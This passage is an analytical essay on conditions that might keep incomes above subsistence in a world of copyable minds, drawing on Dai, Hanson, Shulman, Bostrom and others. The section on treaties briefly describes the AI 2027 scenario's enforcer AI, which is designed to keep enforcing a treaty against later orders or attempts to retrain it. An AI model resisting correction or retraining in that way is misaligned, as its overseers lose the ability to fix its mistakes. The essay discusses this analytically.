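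The same methods could supply a government with loyal staff. It could test one copy's loyalties thoroughly, fill its army and police with identical copies, and replace each copy before its views drifted. It might have enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Shulman noted that this could protect a liberal democracy or create a permanent totalitarian state.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. If all workers are short-lived copies of one mind, none can adapt to a particular job over years, and the mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its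 creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

Hanson's reply is persuasive for ordinary business, where contracts already secure much of the cooperation that loyal copies would provide. It is weaker for armies and police, because someone has to enforce contracts, and an enforcer with reliably loyal copies could hold much more territory than one without them.

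Shulman did not expect brain emulation to come before other kinds of AI. He had made the argument about copyable software in general in a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that companies stop growing partly because the people in them have different interests. Workers hide information and managers have to monitor them, and the resulting costs rise faster than the number of employees. If every worker were a copy of an AGI that served the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AGI could not run a whole economy. A country that arranged this could outcompete those that refused.

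Dai later compared the argument with Shulman's and expected groups of AGIs to grow larger than groups of emulations, because emulations have to choose between specialising and keeping the same values, while copies of an AGI could probably do both. Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had written that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and Hanson did not reply when Dai asked what else coordination required.

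The AI researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling if AGIs reliably do what their overseers intend, but expected existing laws to keep stopping companies from gaining too much power. Shah asked what countries would be competing on, since an inefficient country does not disappear the way an inefficient company does. Dai answered that leaders and voters want military power and prestige, and that countries which fell far behind would have little influence over what happens to the universe. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

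Even if Dai is right about efficiency, his argument supports one organisation per country more directly than one for the whole world. If several countries have similar AI, each can reorganise in the same way, so none gains a lead. A singleton would require some of them to merge, or one to pull far ahead for another reason. Otherwise there will be a few tightly run blocs, and incomes will depend on whether each can limit its own population and defend itself.

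### Many secure communities

Dai recalled in March 2026 that he meant the original list to push back against the idea that the main long-run alternative to a singleton is a Malthusian future. The Strong Security condition counters that idea most directly, because under it many independent powers survive and some stay rich.

Suppose two regions each produce 1,000 units a year, and each person needs 1 unit a year to subsist. The first region caps its population at 100, so income per person is 10. The second grows until it has 1,000 people, each with an income of 1. Of the 1,100 people in both regions, 1,000 are at subsistence, so the global median income is 1. The mean is 2,000 divided by 1,100, or about 1.8.

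In his first comment on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson wrote that strong security might allow high median incomes in the nations that limited their populations, but would not keep the global median high. Dai agreed that security might not be enough, and said that some other effect would have to lead a large majority of nations to adopt population controls. Security would still make this easier, because without it every nation would have to adopt them.

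The required majority is very large. Suppose all regions produce the same amount, a share $s$ of them limit their numbers so that income is $k$ times subsistence, and the rest fill up. A region with a cap then has only $1/k$ as many people as a full one, so people in capped regions are a majority only if

$$\frac{s}{k} > 1-s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

For the median to rise above subsistence, more than 10/11 of regions must limit their populations if $k=10$, and more than 2/3 if $k=2$. A lower cap makes a region's people richer, but it also leaves fewer of them to count towards the median.

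The capped region also has to protect its resources. If it opened its border, people would move in until everyone had 1.8 units a year, and further population growth would bring everyone down to 1. But it has 900 units a year left after feeding its people and can spend them on defence, while the other region has no surplus.

Hanson's 2008 model of space colonisation assumes the kind of defensive advantage that Strong Security needs. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, and Hanson supposed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself for much less than an invasion would cost. He also allowed that long-distance weapons able to destroy an oasis might be affordable. Such weapons could serve an attacker who only wants to remove a rival and doesn't need to capture the resources in usable condition.

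Against an attacker of that kind, a community may have to rely on the threat of retaliation, and Dai's description of the condition mentions mutually assured destruction. Shulman gave a reason to doubt that deterrence would always work. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Individuals who care about their own survival would find that terrible, but a superorganism could restore its numbers from saved copies as it built new hardware from the spoils. If its population doubled every month, recovery would take little more than three months.

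Even if settled regions had perfect defences, others could still take empty territory. In Hanson's model, life at the frontier stays hard even though settled oases are safe, because colonists who spend resources on luxuries fall behind those who spend them on expansion. If the example also had an empty third region that could produce 8,000 units, and settlers from the crowded region filled it, the world would have 9,100 people and a mean income of 1.1. Nobody in the capped region would be poorer, but its share of world output would fall from a half to a tenth.

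Bostrom argued that a group can lose such a contest either by losing its resources and dying out, or by keeping them but becoming an ever smaller fraction of the world. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the growing groups would use up resources that could have supported better lives. If defence really takes few resources, his claim that only a singleton can protect what people value is too strong for territory they already hold, though it remains plausible for everything they have not yet claimed.

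### Treaties and limits on copying

Dai's list has no separate condition for voluntary coordination, which falls between a singleton and a world of secure communities. The commenter soreff described a forcible version, in which nations that limit their own populations also limit their neighbours', with nuclear weapons if necessary. A treaty might achieve the same limits by consent.

Each party does best if all the others restrain themselves and it alone does not. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same problem with funding things that many people value on moral grounds. With millions of independent polities and no way to compel contributions, everyone has a strong incentive to let others pay. Governments have traditionally solved this by force, though Forethought thinks better coordination technology might eventually make voluntary deals possible.

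Shulman proposed one such technology, in which two countries that distrust each other would each contribute copies of loyal emulations to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and all members would see the same sensor data. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide secrets in them. They would also regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had seen. Any member could still alert the world to a violation. A country could therefore let inspectors in without revealing its defences to its rivals.

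In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the enforcer is an AI. American and Chinese AIs design this system, Consensus-1, and make its first priority enforcing a treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Neither government could then secretly use the enforcer for its own purposes, but the two together also could not correct a mistake made by its designers.

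A treaty to keep incomes up among digital minds would have to limit copying. Bostrom pointed out that unlimited copying would soon bankrupt any guaranteed minimum income. If the number of copies doubled every day, one emulation would become a billion claimants in a month. Inspectors might find it easiest to count computers, which are harder to hide than programs, but better software would let each computer run more minds.

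Such a treaty could turn into a singleton, depending on who can enforce it. If the members keep their own forces and can leave, it is an agreement among secure communities and lasts only as long as enough of them stay. If the enforcers can defeat any member and control population sizes everywhere, they have both powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Shulman expected that joint inspection teams on a large enough scale could unite many superorganisms this way, if they did so before colonists had spread too far through space.

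## Capital, growth, memes and disasters

Dai's other four conditions do not require worldwide agreement on population. Nations might avoid overcrowding because it would weaken them, output might grow forever, culture might keep families small, or disasters might keep killing enough people to leave plenty for the survivors.

### Non-Human Capital

Dai claimed that a nation's wealth and power depend on its mix of people and machines, and believed that this was why China had adopted its one-child policy.

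In an invented example, a nation has 1,000 units of resources a year, such as energy. Each machine takes one unit to run and each person takes one unit to support. $K$ machines and $L$ people together produce

$$Y = K^{0.9}L^{0.1}, \qquad K+L=1000.$$

When one unit moves from people to machines, the added machine raises output by a proportion $0.9/K$ and the lost person lowers it by $0.1/L$. Output is greatest when these proportions are equal, which means nine machines for every person. The nation then has 100 people, 900 machines and an output of 722, or about 7.2 per head. A nation with 900 people and 100 machines produces only 125, or 0.14 per head, so it has about a sixth of the output with which to arm itself despite having nine times as many people.

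These figures assume that machines contribute far more to output than they have in the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40%. If the exponent on machines is 0.4, the top of that range, the best mix is 600 people and 400 machines, and output is only 0.85 per person.

Hanson told Dai to learn more about the theory of economic growth, and repeated the advice when Dai asked what was wrong with the argument. The example suggests one possible objection. At the best mix, one more unit of resources adds 0.72 to output whether it runs a machine or supports a person. In a competitive market, a worker therefore earns 0.72, which is also the price of the unit of resources that supports the worker. Average output is high, but anyone who owns nothing lives at subsistence. If most people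 own nothing, median income is at subsistence, as Hanson forecast, even if the nation follows Dai's advice perfectly.

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Dai restated the argument in terms of military power. If nations have claimed all available resources and military strength requires many machines per person, each nation should limit births to avoid growing weaker. In peacetime, its machines could make consumer goods.

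The argument is weakest in peacetime. While there are still resources to claim, a nation that consumes its output falls behind one that reinvests it. If ten units of output could win one more unit of resources, the nation in the example could grow by 7.2% a year by reinvesting everything. A rival that consumed half its output would grow by 3.6% a year, and after a century it would be about a thirtieth of the size. Once nothing is left to claim, output can still go into weapons. Trammell, writing for Forethought in March 2026, pointed out that if the biggest spender almost always wins a war, extra weapons stay just as valuable no matter how many already exist, and military spending can take a growing share of output. High output per head therefore leads to high consumption only if rivals are secure enough to stop competing, or if spending more on weapons eventually stops helping.

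Dai thought the condition might arise in a scenario of Shulman's, where specialised AIs that nobody would consider sentient do most of the work. These AIs count as machines. If the exponent on people falls to 0.01, the best mix is 10 people and 990 machines, which produces about 95 per person. But if people add nothing to output, the most powerful nation has no people. Rivalry would then discourage overcrowding but give governments no reason to keep the people they have.

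If the workers are emulations, the best mix still gives a high average. Suppose a copy needs only 0.01 units of resources. The nation should still use 100 units to support people, which is now enough for 10,000 copies. Output rises to about 1,145, and each copy's share is larger relative to the resources it needs than a human's was. But the copies receive that share only if they own part of the nation's resources; on wages alone, they live at subsistence.

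### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel started from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When capital outgrew the workforce, leaving more hammers than hands to use them, returns to capital fell and wages rose. This check on inequality disappears once machines can do all the work.

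Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Much of poorer households' wealth is housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation.

Over time, they argued, nearly everything would belong to people who started out rich, save the most, invest for long-run growth and can bind their heirs to do the same. People with high birth rates would not end up owning most of the wealth, because each child would receive a smaller share of the family's capital. This changes Hanson's argument about selection, since a fertile group could outnumber everyone else yet own very little. But even the wealthiest might not live well, because people who save almost everything consume very little, however large their fortunes.

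Redistribution could raise the median income, but it would also restore the advantage of large families. Trammell and Patel noted that if governments capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, the people who have the most children could come to dominate the future. Parents would no longer make their children poorer by having more of them. The cap would also reward copying, and copies would multiply much faster than children.

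The two recommended a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because owners could otherwise move their investments to the country that taxed them least. At a 5% interest rate, an investor who puts all new investment in the low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one, while at 100% a year is enough. A commenter thought the essay had overlooked a bigger problem, that AIs would understand new kinds of capital better than people did and would end up owning nearly all of it. In that case, no distribution of shares among humans would protect their incomes for long.

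### Unlimited Growth

Most replies to Hanson's calculation about atoms look for something that can keep growing without using more atoms. Caplan suggested virtual goods. He wrote on Econlib that economics is about value, not matter, and that a simulated world needs only enough detail to satisfy the person inside it. One reader answered that the computing power used to make a virtual world more vivid could run another mind instead, so there would still be a choice between a few rich people and many poor ones. The economist Tyler Cowen thought Caplan had helped Hanson's case, because virtual people would be the easiest to produce.

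Even satisfying every wish might produce only limited value. A reader of Caplan's second post pointed out that someone with infinitely many wishes would satisfy the most important ones first. If each wish is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth only twice as much as the first.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Holden Karnofsky calculated how good life would have to become if the economy kept growing at 2% a year. After 9,150 years, there could be one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second was worth as much as the world's current annual output. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky accepted that this was possible in theory but saw no positive reason to expect it, since the present trend is only a couple of centuries old.

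Nick Szabo, who writes the blog Unenumerated, proposed storing information in photons instead of atoms. A photon can have any of an enormous range of frequencies, so Szabo estimated that it might store at least $10^{30}$ bits. Turning most of the sun's matter into photons would require a practical way to break up protons. Nobody has found one, and it may be impossible. The speed at which a given amount of energy can process information is also limited, however much information it stores.

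Even a gain of $10^{30}$ allows only about 100 doublings, because $10^{30}$ is about $2^{100}$. These would last 1,500 years if output doubled every fifteen years, or 10,000 years if it doubled every century. An emulation economy that doubled every month would use them up in a little over eight years. Szabo agreed that photons would only delay the Malthusian outcome.

New universes could do better, because their number might grow exponentially. When a commenter suggested sending surplus population to them, Hanson replied that being able to create a universe did not mean being able to push $10^{70}$ creatures into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, answered that if people could travel into a new universe and use a small fraction of its resources to create more, they would have an investment they could repeat forever, which would outpace any population that grew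 more slowly than the rate of return. Hanson agreed, but said that this assumed far more than the possibility of new universes.

How fast people could create new universes matters as much as whether they could create them at all. If each universe could produce another every fifty years, resources would grow faster than a population that doubled once a century. But if emulations doubled in number every month, each universe would have to produce another within a month for resources to keep up. Copying therefore makes Unlimited Growth much harder to achieve, even if physics sets no final limit.

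In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) gave more general reasons to expect limits. They imagined turning the whole mass of the Milky Way into humans, each producing $10^{100}$ dollars of value a year. Even then, the average return on today's wealth would be only 0.3% a year over 100,000 years. They also argued that value of any kind must be finite, because a finite region of space can be in only finitely many states.

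Sandberg and Manheim's second argument does little to support Hanson's timetable. They calculated that the galaxy could store about $10^{134}$ bits, enough to write down a number with $3\times10^{133}$ digits. If value could grow as large as that number, it could double once a century for $10^{136}$ years. They doubted that anything people care about consists of storing huge numbers, so the limit on growth again depends on what minds can value.

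They answered the objection that physics may be wrong by arguing that new theories usually refine old ones, and that relativity and quantum mechanics set stricter limits than earlier physics had. They still gave infinite resources a very small but nonzero probability. Of the four conditions, only Unlimited Growth would make Hanson's arithmetic irrelevant, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

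### Selfish Memes

In Dai's fifth condition, ideas that draw people's time and money away from children keep ahead of genes that resist them. Hanson objected that raising children might itself be a good way to spread ideas. Dai replied that even if ideas favouring large families became dominant, a new idea could appear at any moment and divert people again.

Dai later wondered whether a few rich altruists could keep inventing irresistible entertainments faster than evolution could respond. Something similar may already be happening without any such altruists. Trammell cited Yanagimoto (2026), which suggests that people have fewer children partly because other uses of time keep improving, while raising a child is about as fun as before.

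One commenter offered the Amish as a counterexample. Members who are drawn to modern life leave, and the most committed stay and have children, so each generation may be less drawn to it than the last. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that the Amish population grew by 5.1% a year from 1984 to 1992 and by 3.2% a year from 2008 to 2012, when it was about 251,000. At the lower rate, it would reach ten billion in about 330 years.

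The same reader did not expect this to happen, because Amish communities expand by buying farmland and would eventually be unable to buy more. Another asked how an all-Amish United States would fight off invaders who had drones. Both objections are reasonable, but they are specific to the Amish. Hanson's argument requires only that some group has large families and can support and defend itself.

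Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, estimated how much selection might matter by 2100. The United Nations' model assumes that once a country has completed the transition to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that biologists use for inherited traits. Children from large families make up more than their share of the next generation, and they partly inherit the tendency to have many children. Based on studies of twins and families, Collins and Page assumed that genes explain 30% of the variation in fertility.

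| Projection for the end of the century | UN model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

These results depend on a strong assumption. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the average child comes from a family with exactly one more child than the average woman has. Multiplying this difference by 0.3 raises fertility by 0.3 children per generation, or about one child per century, and nothing in the equation stops the rise.

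Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, objected that fertility in developed countries had not been rising in this way over the previous half century. They divided women into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. Let $F$ be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and $p$ the chance that each daughter is also of the high-fertility type. If no daughters of low-fertility women switch, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

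$$p \times F < 1.$$

If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and each daughter has an 80% chance of being high-fertility, then each woman has an average of 0.96 high-fertility daughters. Arenberg and colleagues showed that the population can shrink even if some daughters of low-fertility women become high-fertility. In their example, low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom become high-fertility, and the total population still falls by about 1.3% per generation in the long run.

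They also found fertility falling in nearly all the high-fertility groups they examined. Across birth cohorts from the early 1950s to the late 1980s, the number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 of the groups they divided Indian women into. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but fertility in both groups fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

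The Amish do not yet fit this pattern. Their population grows 3.2% a year, net of departures, which multiplies it by about 2.2 in a 25-year generation and implies that $p\times F$ is roughly 2.2. They could therefore lose half of the children who now stay and still grow. Arenberg and colleagues are right that inheritance alone doesn't guarantee growth, but low fertility in most groups isn't enough to prevent it either. Preventing it requires cultural influences that keep every group like the Amish from growing, or that stop each one's growth before it gets too large. A coauthor of the Collins and Page paper later acknowledged on Overcoming Bias that whether fertility will return to above replacement is an open question.

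Dai defended this condition only for a future without uploaded minds. When another commenter objected that memes would be in Malthusian competition for human attention, he answered that memes do not matter morally, so their poverty would not be a problem if humans lived well. That answer does not work for emulations, because an emulation is a person made of software.

Copying also skips childhood, when culture most shapes people's beliefs. Children spend years meeting ideas their parents reject, but a copy starts with all of its original's beliefs, including any enthusiasm for making more copies. In Arenberg and colleagues' terms, $p$ is close to 1, so any lineage that makes more than one lasting copy of each member grows. Some copies may change their minds later, but the lineage can go back to a saved version that has not. Selfish Memes could therefore plausibly keep biological populations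 small for a long time, but it would do little to limit growth through copying.

### Disease, warfare and other disasters

When a disaster kills people but leaves fields and tools intact, each survivor has more land and equipment, so incomes stay above subsistence until births restore the population. Suppose a region produces 1,000 units a year and its population doubles from 125 to 250 over a century, after which a plague kills half. Income per head falls from 8 to 4, then returns to 8. If such a plague comes every century, income per head never falls below 4, while subsistence is 1.

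The Black Death is the standard historical case. ACOUP describes downward pressure on European wages before the plague and upward pressure afterwards. One of Dai's commenters suspected that part of the rise was inflation, since fewer people shared the same quantity of coins. Another replied with estimates that English wages, measured against a basket of goods, also rose after the plague and peaked around 1450.

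The gains could last longer if higher incomes kept death rates high. Richer survivors might buy more goods made in crowded, unhealthy towns, and rulers who collected more tax might fight more wars. If these changes raised death rates enough, the population could stop growing while incomes were still well above subsistence.

This is a poor way to escape poverty, because income per head counts only the living. In the invented region, each plague kills 125 people, leaving the other 125 twice as rich. One commenter noted that the condition keeps the worst feature of Malthus's account, which is that much of the population does not survive to reproduce. Disasters are also an unreliable check on population. ACOUP doubts that the Black Death would have been much less deadly if Europe had had 10 or 15% fewer people, so a disaster need not arrive when the population is large or stop when it is small.

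Disasters would have to be far more frequent to restrain emulations. If a population of copies doubled every month, disasters would have to destroy half of it every month. They would also have to destroy computers, because saved copies could replace the dead as soon as hardware was available. But computers are also the means of production, so destroying them would reduce output as well as the population that shares it.
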